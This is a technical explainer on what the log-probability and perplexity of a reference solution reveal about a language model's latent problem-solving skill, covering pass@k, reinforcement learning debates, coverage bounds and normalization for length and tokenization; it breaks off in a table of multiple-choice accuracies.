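# What the log-probability of a reference solution shows about a language model's latent skill

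## What does it mean to score a reference solution?

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. People mostly use such a model to write. A computer draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. People can also use the model to score a finished text, such as a correct worked solution to a mathematics problem. They record the probability the model gives to each token in the text and add up the logarithms of those probabilities. The sum is the text's log-probability under the model. A reference solution is a correct worked solution written by a person or another model, and the model under test only reads it.

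A model may fail a problem nineteen times out of twenty and still have most of the ability needed to solve it. Latent skill is ability that a model has but seldom shows in a single ordinary attempt. Researchers measure the log-probability of a correct solution in the hope that it reveals some of this skill, even when the model's own attempts fail.

### From token probabilities to a score

Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the solution and $T$ for its number of tokens, and let $q_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token number $t$ once it has read the problem and the tokens before that one. By the chain rule of probability,

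$$P(y\mid x)=q_1\,q_2\cdots q_T,\qquad \log P(y\mid x)=\log q_1+\log q_2+\dots+\log q_T.$$

This factorization is exact for any text, including text the model would almost never write. Each factor is conditioned on the preceding tokens of the reference solution, even where the model would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

Suppose a shirt costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount, and a model has to give the original price as a single expression. The reference solution is 80 / 0.8, which the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits into "80", "/", "0.8" and an end-of-text marker. The model gives "80" a probability of 0.5 as the first token. After "80", it gives "/" only 0.1, because it gives 0.7 to "×", the start of the tempting wrong answer 80 × 1.2. After "80 /", it gives "0.8" a probability of 0.8, and after the whole expression it gives the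 end marker 0.9. The probability of the solution is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036. Its log-probability is the sum of the four natural logarithms, −0.693 − 2.303 − 0.223 − 0.105 = −3.324 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Almost 70% of that total comes from the one token where the solution divides and the wrong answer multiplies. The next token's probability of 0.8 is conditional on the division sign, which teacher forcing supplies. If the model continued from "80" on its own, it would write "×" seven times out of ten, and in those cases the 0.8 would not apply.

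Perplexity is the same information averaged over tokens and turned back into a plain number. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define it for a response that the same model, another model or a human may have written:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\log P(y\mid x)}{T}\right).$$

For the shirt solution, perplexity is exp(3.324/4), or about 2.3, as if the model had picked among 2.3 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is less surprising to the model. The negative log-probability is also the number of nats needed to encode the text when the model's predictions serve as the coding scheme. Dividing by ln 2 gives bits, so the shirt solution takes about 4.8 bits to encode. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) start from this compression view in *Excess Description Length of Learning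 Generalizable Predictors*.

Real solutions run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so their raw probabilities are tiny. Even if a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 500-token solution has a probability of about 10⁻²³, or a log-probability of −53 nats.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Much of the current interest in latent skill comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training starts from a base model, which here means the model before reinforcement learning. This model has often only been pretrained on a large body of text, but sometimes it has also been tuned to follow instructions. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check scores each attempt 1 if it ends in the correct answer (or, for code, passes the tests) and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes the successful attempts more probable and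 the failures less probable, without ever showing the model a worked solution.

To see what this changes, researchers compare the two models over many attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct; pass@1 is average accuracy. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write the success probability $p$ on a problem as the sum of the probabilities the model assigns to each correct attempt. This sum, the model's correct mass, equals pass@1. If attempts are independent, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

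The equality holds for the distribution that the attempts are sampled from, which is usually an altered version of the model's own. Yue and colleagues, like many others, sample at temperature 0.6, which exaggerates the differences between token probabilities, and with a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least probable tokens. In the shirt example, temperature 0.6 raises the odds of "×" over "/" from 7 to 1 to about 26 to 1. A log-probability from the unaltered distribution therefore describes a slightly different sampler from the one used for most published pass@k figures.

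Nobody observes $p$ directly. The usual estimator of pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They draw $n\ge k$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over problems

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

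The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. Plugging the observed rate $c/n$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the formula is concave in $p$. With one success in ten samples and $k=5$, the unbiased estimate is 0.5 and the plug-in estimate is 0.41.

Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% within a hundred. On three example problems from the set, a single sample was correct with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Eight attempts at the hardest would include a correct program about 4% of the time, so someone who stopped there would nearly always conclude that the model could not solve it. A hundred attempts would include one about 39% of the time.

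### Two readings of latent skill

People use "latent" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, the sampling reading, a model has a skill if it would produce a correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the word this way when it describes a base model that is unreliable in one attempt but retains "latent solution mass" that repeated attempts can recover.

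The definition needs the word "realistic" because a language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any string of tokens, so a correct solution is almost always possible. Yue and colleagues point out that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce one, given an astronomically large number of attempts. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) therefore use the term "accessible support" for the behaviours a model can practically produce under finite budgets. Some behaviours appear regularly in ordinary sampling, some are rare and need many samples, and others require a series of improbable intermediate steps that sampling seldom gets through. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator and that the boundaries between these groups depend on the decoding method and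 the budget, so a skill can count as latent with 1,024 attempts but not with 64.

A model may also reach a correct final answer by luck. Yue and colleagues read their base model's attempts at 25 grade-school word problems that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They found the same for 5 out of 6 of the hardest problems in a 2024 competition, leaving out one ambiguous case. The samples are small, but guessing does not seem to explain most of the rare successes.

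On the more generous elicitation reading, a model has the skill if a better prompt or a little training would bring it out. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 10.00% of them per attempt before reinforcement learning and 19.32% after. The trained version opened its answers with the word "Alright". Forcing the original model to begin with that word, and changing nothing else, raised its accuracy to 13.23%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that the base model's results improved on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer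 in any of the boxes a response contained, so part of its apparent failure came from where it put the answer.

Donoway and colleagues say the distinction matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a missing one takes more information. They add that the two can look identical from the outside because both may produce the same failures.

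A solution's log-probability always depends on a particular prompt, so it fits the sampling reading more naturally than the elicitation reading. Adding "Alright" to the prompt changes the distribution and the score. A low score under a plain prompt therefore leaves the elicitation reading largely open, and although one can rescore the solution under other prompts, nobody can try them all.

### Does training teach, or make reliable?

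The score is meant to inform a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model new abilities or makes existing ones reliable. Yue and colleagues argue for the second view. On 821 held-out competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1%. After 450 training steps, pass@1 had risen to 28.3% and pass@256 had fallen to 63.9%. With up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved 19, and the base model solved those 19 and four others. This evidence suggests that training moved probability toward some solutions the base model could already find and away from others.

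The way RLVR works gives a reason to expect something like this. It learns from the model's own successes, so if no attempt at a problem is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and argues that outside structure, such as a curriculum of graded problems, can get around it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that pass@256 declines but dispute the inference drawn from it. If a problem yields even one success in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 1, so further training on it cannot raise that figure but can narrow the range of solutions the model writes. The overall decline is therefore a net result that may hide real gains. They followed problems on which the base model had failed all 256 attempts and found that a non-trivial fraction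 became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These results come from 7-billion-parameter models and a single training set. Also, 256 failures do not mean that the probability of success is zero, since a model with a 0.002 chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. The paper analyzes this sampling noise, but "unsolvable" still means only that the model found no solution in a given number of attempts.

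Part of the disagreement may be about words. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) observes that the chance of getting through a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step of a twenty-step solution right with probability 0.7 succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. At 0.95 per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, yet it now regularly solves a problem that was out of reach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a consensus that the outcome depends on how close the base model already was. That seems to overstate the agreement, since Zhang and colleagues still called the question debated in October 2026.

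### The appeal of the score, and its difficulties

Sampling is least informative about problems that a base model rarely or never solves, which are the hardest cases in the dispute. A success rate measured from n attempts moves in steps of 1/n, so chances well below 1/n will usually all be measured as zero. Even 1,024 straight failures are compatible with a success chance of 0.003, which would produce them about one time in twenty, and also with a chance of one in a trillion. The difference between those two base models is a good part of what separates making a skill reliable from teaching it. Sampling can also take a lot of compute, since at the limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt that Yue and colleagues set, 1,024 attempts can use nearly 17 million tokens on a single problem.

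Scoring a thousand-token reference solution takes one pass through the model, since current architectures compute the probabilities at every position of a supplied text together. Scoring involves no random sampling, so the result is the same each time, up to hardware rounding. The score is also graded, so two models that both fail every attempt may give the same solution log-probabilities of −60 and −300 nats, and a single model's score may climb steadily during training while its success rate stays at zero. The method doesn't need an automatic answer check, so it also works for proofs, provided someone knows that the reference proof is right. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, provides a precedent for trusting likelihood. It found that lower average loss on ordinary text, which is the same quantity with its sign reversed, went with consistent gains across a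 broad range of language tasks.

This score is hard to interpret for several reasons. Most problems have many valid solutions, and a model can assign very little probability to the reference solution but much more to others. The total log-probability falls with every added token and depends on the tokenizer, so comparisons need some adjustment, such as bits per byte (the negative log-probability in bits divided by the text's length in bytes). Hundreds of routine tokens can outweigh the decisive step, the few tokens that introduce the idea the rest of the solution depends on. A terse human proof may score badly because of its wording, even if the model has no trouble with the mathematics. Recall alone may give a good score to a solution that was in the training data. Whether models with better scores go on to solve more problems has to be tested empirically. Yue and colleagues measured the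 base model's perplexity on solutions written after reinforcement learning, but a low perplexity there need not mean that the base model would often have written them. Reinforcement learning can also change the probability of texts the model did not write, so a reference solution may become less likely even as the model gets better at the problem.

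## What does the probability of one solution say about the chance of solving the problem?

In the shirt example, the reference solution 80 / 0.8 had a probability of 0.036. The expression 80 × 1.25 also comes to 100 dollars, and it uses the multiplication sign, which the model is more likely to produce after "80". Suppose the model gives "1.25" a probability of 0.1 after "80 ×", and gives the end marker 0.9 as before. The second solution then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0315. A single attempt can't produce both expressions, so their probabilities add, and the model's chance of a correct answer is at least 0.0675, of which the reference solution accounts for little more than half.

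In general, let $C$ be the set of all correct solutions to a problem $x$, and let $y^*$ be the reference solution, which is one member of $C$. The correct mass is

$$M(x)=\sum_{y\in C}P(y\mid x)\;\ge\;P(y^*\mid x).$$

Since no term in the sum is negative, the probability of the reference solution is a lower bound on the chance of success in one attempt, and $1-(1-P(y^*\mid x))^k$ is a lower bound on pass@k. There is no matching upper bound, because a model that gives the reference a low probability may almost never solve the problem, or may solve it every time with a different solution.

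Which solutions belong to $C$ depends on how they are checked. Comparing only final answers lets in lucky guesses that a proof checker would reject, so a model's correct mass on a problem can differ between the two checks.

It helps to split the score in two. Let $r$ be the reference's share of the correct mass, which is the probability that a correct attempt would turn out to be exactly this text. Then $P(y^*\mid x)=M\,r$, and

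$$-\log P(y^*\mid x)=-\log M-\log r.$$

The first term on the right depends on how often the model succeeds, and the second depends only on how unusual this particular text is among the model's correct solutions. Scoring a single reference gives only the sum of the two terms, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

### How weak is the bound?

A 200-token solution with a perplexity of 1.3, which is fairly low, has a log-probability of −200 × ln 1.3 = −52.5 nats, or a probability of about 10⁻²³. This is a lower bound on the model's chance of solving the problem, but it is too small to be useful. If the model actually solves the problem 60% of the time, the first term accounts for −ln 0.6 = 0.5 of the 52.5 nats and the second for the other 52. If the model solved it once in a thousand attempts, the first term would be 6.9 nats. The first term therefore differs by only 6.4 nats between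 a model that usually succeeds and one that almost never does. That is about an eighth of the score, and ordinary variation in the second term can easily hide it.

Most of the second term comes from wording. Suppose that at 76 of the 200 tokens the model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two equally good continuations ("so" or "thus", "a + b" or "b + a"), and gives the other 124 tokens a probability of 1. It can then write 2⁷⁶ different texts, all correct, so it solves the problem every time. Yet each text has a probability of only 2⁻⁷⁶, which is again about 10⁻²³ and corresponds to a perplexity of 1.3.

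A second model has 66 of these harmless choices. It also gives a probability of 1/1,024 to the token that starts the key idea, and any other token at that point leads to a wrong answer. The reference therefore has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻⁷⁶, the same as under the first model, even though the first model always solves the problem and the second solves it about once in a thousand attempts.

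Differences in method further widen the gap between the reference's probability and the model's chance of solving the problem. A model that nearly always completes the square will give little probability to a reference that factors the quadratic. The choice of method may take only a token or two and lower the log-probability by a few nats, much less than wording does, but the reference may then follow a method unlike any the model uses well. Detours in long reasoning traces also widen the gap, since an attempt may take a wrong turn, correct it and still reach the right answer.

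*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes measurements that indicate how improbable a single response can be when a model reasons at length. One of the base models has 1.5 billion parameters and learned from the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it averaged 85% accuracy, 5,700 tokens per response and an entropy of 0.42 nats per token. Entropy is the expected negative log-probability of the next token, so multiplying it by the average length gives a typical response a log-probability of about −2,400 nats, or a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This estimate is crude and probably too extreme, because they sampled at temperature 0.6, which favours likelier tokens. Even a tenth of that log-probability would mean a probability near 10⁻¹⁰⁰, for responses that are right 85% of the time. The entropy of the final answers was only 0.46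 nats, about that of a choice among 1.6 equally likely answers, so nearly all of the model's uncertainty was about which text it would write rather than which answer it would reach.

The bound becomes more informative as the number of valid forms shrinks. If a prompt asks for only a multiple-choice letter and only "B" counts, then $C$ has a single member and the probability of "B" equals the correct mass. A short answer with a few valid forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, is nearly as easy, because one can list the forms and add up their probabilities. However, this measures the ability to answer at once. A model that needs three hundred tokens of working may give the right letter a low probability as its first token and still reach it reliably when the prompt lets it write out the working first.

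### When is a solution too improbable to sample?

Wu and colleagues use a threshold, ε, for the probability below which sampling will not find a solution in practice. Different versions of their paper apply it to different things. In one version, a single correct completion belongs to the model's "empirical support" only if its probability exceeds ε.

An appendix to that version derives a value for ε from the number of samples. A text with probability $p$ fails to appear in $k$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^k$, which is at most $e^{-pk}$. If $p$ were greater than $-\ln(0.05)/k$, the chance of $k$ misses in a row would be below 5%. After $k$ misses one can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that

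$$p\;\le\;\frac{-\ln 0.05}{k}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{k}.$$

With 8,192 samples per question, the number Wu and colleagues used for many of their mathematics comparisons, the limit is 3.66 × 10⁻⁴.

The algebra is correct, but almost no single text a model writes would meet the threshold. A probability of 3.66 × 10⁻⁴ is a log-probability of −7.9 nats, which a 200-token solution reaches only if its perplexity is below 1.04. The MATH500 responses described above would miss the threshold by hundreds of nats. A 1,000-token trace with a perplexity of 1.17, the lowest that Wu and colleagues report for reasoning traces from other models, would also miss it.

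Another version of the paper applies the threshold to the question instead. It calls a question accessible if the total probability $M$ of all correct responses, under the decoding settings in use, exceeds ε. This definition is more useful, and the derivation carries over with $M$ in place of $p$. If none of $k$ samples is correct, $M$ is at most about $3/k$ with 95% confidence, which is 0.012 for 256 samples. A single solution's log-probability falling below $\log(3/k)$ doesn't show that sampling could not solve the problem, because the bound applies to $M$, and that solution's probability is only one term in the sum.

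The rule describes the altered distribution that the samples come from. With a top-p of 0.95, a reference that contains even one discarded token has a sampling probability of exactly zero. The rule's 95% confidence level applies to each question separately, so among a hundred questions whose correct mass is just above $3/k$, about five will still show no success in $k$ samples.

A set of dice problems in the same paper shows that a model can have a small chance of solving many problems that it fails in a few attempts. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved none of them with up to four attempts each, 20% with 64 attempts, 48% with 1,024 and all of them with 8,192. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 18% with one attempt and all of them with 32. Some of the base model's successes after many attempts may be lucky guesses, because the answers are short fractions and the check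 covers only the final answer.

Questions near the threshold can also switch between solved and unsolved by chance. A question with a correct mass of $1/k$ yields at least one success in $k$ samples about 63% of the time, so two runs of the same model would disagree about it nearly half the time. Across 3,404 questions, Wu and colleagues found 36 that only the reinforcement-trained model solved and 163 that only the base model solved. Resampling alone could produce many of these switches, but it should produce roughly as many in each direction, so the imbalance needs another explanation.

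### Why can average log-loss mislead?

Researchers usually average log-probabilities over many problems, and this average can misrank models even if every problem has a single valid answer and the bound is exact. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two models and two problems. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 1 on one problem and 0 on the other. The second gives it a probability of 0.1 on both. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 50% and the second 10%. With more attempts, the first stays at 50%, while the second overtakes it at the seventh attempt and approaches 100%. The average log-probability is minus infinity for the first model and −2.3 nats for the second, so it ranks them correctly for seven or more attempts and wrongly for fewer.

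Training on log-loss can improve a model's single attempts while making repeated attempts less successful. Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open base model from Meta, on 12,000 mathematics problems to give final answers without any working, and tested it on 500 others. Between the first and fourth passes through the training data, pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. With about 4,000 attempts per problem, the share solved fell from 82.5% to 63.0%. Pass@1 and pass@256 cannot move in opposite directions on a single problem, because pass@k rises whenever the correct mass does. Chen and colleagues attribute the opposite movements across problems to overconfidence. Training concentrated probability on each problem's top answer, and many of those answers were wrong, so further samples mostly repeated the same mistake.

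Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a more general theory. They study best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ responses and a reward picks the best. When the reward is a reliable right-or-wrong check, this succeeds exactly when at least one response is correct. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the training data would write $y$ in response to $x$. The coverage profile of the model is

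$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

The profile measures how often the model is at least $N$ times less likely than the source to write the source's response to a randomly drawn problem. Despite its name, it measures failure, so lower is better.

Dividing by the source's own probability removes much of the effect of wording. If a text has a probability of 10⁻²³ under the model, but the source would write exactly that text with a probability of 10⁻²², the model is only ten times less likely to write it. On any one problem, the model gives every covered solution more than $1/N$ of the source's probability, so its correct mass is more than $1/N$ times the chance that the source writes a correct solution that the model covers. If the source is always right and the model covers 90% of its solutions at $N=100$, the correct mass is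 at least 0.009, and at least one of 500 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time.

Average log-loss is a cruder summary of the same ratio. The logarithm of the ratio, $\log(\pi/P)$, is the number of nats by which the model falls short of the source on a given text. The mean shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals the expected log-loss minus a constant that depends only on the source. The coverage profile is the probability that the shortfall is at least $\log N$. Suppose one model falls short by 2 nats on every problem, and another matches the source on 90% of problems and falls short by 20 nats on the rest. Both have a mean shortfall of 2 nats and therefore the same log-loss. If the source is always right and neither model has any other correct solutions, the first model has a pass@1 of 13.5% and solves nearly every problem within 100 attempts. The second has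 a pass@1 of 90% and solves almost no additional problems within 100 attempts.

Chen, Huang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. KL divergence improved steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two predicted pass@N about equally well for small $N$, and coverage predicted it better for large $N$. Length is part of the reason, because the KL divergence of whole texts tends to grow with length. On the graph task, its final value grew in proportion to length, while final coverage stayed the same. Chen, Huang and colleagues also prove that $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most the KL divergence divided by $\log(N/e)$, so a low enough KL divergence guarantees good coverage. But with a divergence of 10 nats, guaranteeing that at most 10% is uncovered requires an $N$ of about 10⁴⁴.

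Their main theorem helps to explain why next-token training can leave good solutions within reach even when the total log-loss is large. For the model that maximizes the likelihood of $n$ training examples, and for $N\ge 8$, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to constant factors,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\}+\frac{\log\mathcal N(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

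Here $\varepsilon$ is a degree of precision, unrelated to the sampling threshold, and $c$ is a constant. $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is the number of distributions needed to approximate every model in the class to within $\varepsilon$ nats on every text, which measures how rich the class is. Text length does not appear explicitly, but $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ can depend on it. The idea of the proof is that each training text whose probability a model underestimates by a factor of $N$ lowers the model's log-likelihood by about $\log N$, so a model that does this on many texts cannot be the one that maximizes likelihood.

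The assumptions are strong. Some model in the class must reproduce the source exactly, the examples must be independent pairs of prompt and response, and training must find the exact maximum. Test prompts must come from the same distribution as training prompts. The source must also solve the task with reasonable probability, since a model that imitates it perfectly will fail where it fails. The paper relaxes some of these conditions. When it studies ordinary one-pass gradient descent on a simplified class of models instead of assuming the exact maximum, coverage can again depend on length, but normalizing the gradients removes this dependence.

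Chen, Huang and colleagues describe good coverage as necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. It is not strictly necessary when a task checks only answers, because a model could solve every problem by methods the source never uses and so have perfect accuracy despite very poor coverage. They allow for this by defining a weaker, answer-level coverage, which compares the probabilities of final answers and is sufficient when only the answer matters. Poor coverage of the texts in a solution manual is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot solve the exercises.

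### How can one get closer to the correct mass?

Adding the probabilities of several distinct correct solutions gives a tighter lower bound, but the gain is small even with many references. The logarithm of a sum of $m$ probabilities exceeds the largest single log-probability by at most $\ln m$, so a hundred references add at most 4.6 nats to the best one, and a million add at most 13.8. The gap in the 200-token example was 52 nats. A varied set of references is still useful because it may include a method that the model is much more likely to use than the rest.

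Grouping solutions by final answer deals with wording more directly. If $z$ is the working and $a$ the correct answer, the probability of reaching $a$ is the sum over all possible workings of $P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z)$. That sum is infeasible to compute exactly, but one can estimate it by having the model write a hundred workings and averaging the probability it gives to the correct answer at the end of each. If all hundred attempts end in wrong answers but the correct answer had an average probability of 0.002, the estimate is 0.002, whereas counting successes would give zero. The advantage over counting is largest when the workings leave the answer uncertain. If the arithmetic has just arrived at 96, the model will give almost no probability to the correct answer of 100.

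The probability of a method is harder to measure, because a method covers an open-ended set of texts and no single position in them gives its total probability. A researcher can estimate it by sampling solutions, having a person or another model sort them by method, and counting how often the reference's method appears. If that method never appears in $k$ samples, the $3/k$ rule applies again.

Reference solutions have something to add only where the correct mass is too small for counting successes. If another model wrote them and its probabilities are available, one can use a standard method called importance sampling. Let $g(y\mid x)$ be the probability with which the writer produces $y$, including the effect of its temperature and truncation. Draw $n$ solutions from the writer and compute

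$$\hat M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[y_i\in C]\,\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{g(y_i\mid x)},$$

where the indicator is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $\hat M$ is the part of the correct mass that lies on solutions the writer can produce, so on average it never exceeds $M$. Since $\hat M$ cannot be negative, Markov's inequality limits the chance that it exceeds $20M$ to 5%. With 95% confidence, then, the correct mass is at least $\hat M/20$. If the average comes to $e^{-10}$, the bound is about 2 in a million, a level that successful counting would need hundreds of thousands of attempts to detect.

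This estimate also gets worse as solutions get longer. If the model under test assigns 0.05 nats per token less log-probability than the writer does, the gap is 10 nats for a 200-token solution and 250 nats for a 5,000-token trace. On long texts, a few rare solutions with very large weights may make up most of the sum. A small sample will usually miss them, so the estimate will usually be far too low. The bound remains valid but is again nearly uninformative.

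When a human wrote the solution, $g$ is unknown. Chen, Huang and colleagues note that coverage, too, generally can't be estimated without the source's probabilities, so they suggest comparing candidate models with each other. For each pair of models, their method measures the share of texts in a data set to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. It then selects the model whose largest share against any rival is smallest. On the graph task, this picked better checkpoints for pass@N than choosing the lowest KL divergence did. The method can rank models on human-written solutions, but it doesn't estimate any model's correct mass.

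## How should the score be adjusted for length and tokenization?

Researchers have several ways to adjust a solution's log-probability for its length and for the tokenizer. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a program for testing language models, describes four forms of the score in its note *multiple choice normalization*. The note is about ranking the options of a multiple-choice question, but anyone scoring a worked solution has to choose among the same forms.

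### Four forms of the score

Let $L=\log P(y\mid x)$ be the total log-probability of the solution, $T$ its length in tokens and $B$ its length in bytes. The four forms are

$$L,\qquad \frac{L}{T},\qquad \frac{-L}{B\ln 2},\qquad L-\log P(y\mid x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the prompt without the problem, perhaps just the word "Solution:".

The total, $L$, gives the chance that the model writes exactly this text. A lower bound on the chance of solving the problem should be calculated from this total, which has to include the end-of-text marker. In the shirt example, "80 / 0.8" has a probability of 0.036 with the marker and 0.04 without it. The higher figure is the chance that a response begins this way, so it also counts responses that go on to write 80 / 0.85.

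The per-token mean, $L/T$, measures how predictable the average token was, as perplexity does. Bits per byte measures how compactly the model could encode the text, in a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. EleutherAI's version is the log-probability per byte, which differs only in sign and unit. Subtracting the text's log-probability without the problem from its log-probability with the problem measures how much more likely the text becomes when the model is given the problem. This difference is the pointwise mutual information between the problem and the text.

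The total log-probability and the per-token mean can rank two texts differently. Suppose a correct solution has 40 tokens with a log-probability of −0.6 nats each, and a wrong one has 10 tokens at −1.0 nat each. The totals are −24 and −10, so the model is about 1.2 million times as likely to write the wrong text. The per-token means are −0.6 and −1.0, which puts the correct solution first. Both rankings are accurate, but the total measures how likely the model is to write the whole text, while the mean measures how predictable each token is on average. The total favours short texts, and it can mislead about skill because a longer solution usually has many more rewordings that would be just as correct.

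The mean has the opposite weakness, because predictable padding can raise it. Adding 30 tokens of stock phrasing to the wrong solution, at 0.1 nats each, lowers its total to −13, since padding can only make the text less probable. But its mean rises from −1.0 to −0.325, above the correct solution's −0.6. Padding can also lower bits per byte. If a model needs 2 bits to encode one half in either notation, that is 0.67 bits per byte for 1/2 but 0.18 for the 11-character typesetting command \frac{1}{2}.

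Subtracting the score without the problem removes some of the penalty for phrases that are rare in any context, but it also rewards copying from the problem. Suppose that without the problem, the model gives the four tokens of the shirt solution probabilities of 0.001, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.5. The log-probability is then −14.5 nats, so reading the problem adds 11.2. More than half of this gain, 6.2 nats, comes from "80", which the model only had to copy. The division sign contributes nothing, because its probability is 0.1 with or without the problem.

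### Models with different tokenizers

Two models may cut the same solution into different numbers of tokens. Take a 400-byte solution that model A reads as 100 tokens and model B as 130:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 130 |
| Nats per token | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Perplexity | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| Total log-probability (nats) | −50 | −52 |
| Bits per byte | 0.180 | 0.188 |

Model B has the lower perplexity, but model A is about 7.4 times as likely to write the solution. Model B's tokenizer splits text into smaller pieces, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict from the first, which lowers its perplexity. Two models that gave every string the same probability would still get different per-token means if their tokenizers differed. EleutherAI leaves the per-token mean out of its testing program for this reason.

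On a single text, bits per byte always ranks models in the same order as the total, because it divides every total by the same 400 bytes. The division matters only when someone combines texts of different lengths.

Even the total misses some probability, because a model can usually produce the same string from several sequences of tokens. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" can be tokenized as cab, ca + b, c + ab, or c + a + b. A standard tokenizer always picks the same one of these, and the usual score counts only that one. The string's actual probability is the sum over all four, so the usual score is a lower bound here as well.

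A long text has too many tokenizations to add up all their probabilities, but importance sampling can estimate the sum. Cao and Rimell (2021) did this in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, using 128 tokenizations of each document and models trained on news. Including the alternative tokenizations lowered perplexity per word by up to 1.9% on abstracts of English scientific papers and 0.9% on German web text, and hardly at all on news. A 1.9% reduction is about 0.019 nats per word, or about 4 nats over a 200-word solution.

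Chirkova and colleagues measured how much log-probability is lost by scoring only the standard tokenization, using GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The loss was below 0.5% of the log-probability in about half of their sixteen combinations of model and data, and below 2% in all of them. It was 0.56% on Python code, 0.98% on C++ code, and highest, at 1.99%, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. Long, rare words seem to account for part of the loss. For about 90% of the words in Wikipedia articles, the standard tokenization's estimated share of the probability was above 99.9%, but for "temnospondyls", an extinct group of amphibians, it was below half.

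A 2% loss on either model in the table would be about 1 nat, too little to overturn model A's 2-nat lead. On a long trace with a negative log-probability of 2,400 nats, 1% is 24 nats, though differences in wording can easily have a larger effect. Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards, and neither measured worked mathematics, where formulas and long numbers might give different results.

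### What multiple-choice tests show

Multiple-choice tests offer a way to compare the forms, since each form picks an option and the answer key shows which picks were right. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, tried them on sixteen sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. For the subtraction, they replaced the question with a short stub such as "because" or "? the answer is:". These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model on three of the sets:

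| Test | Total | Per-token mean | Total minus score without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
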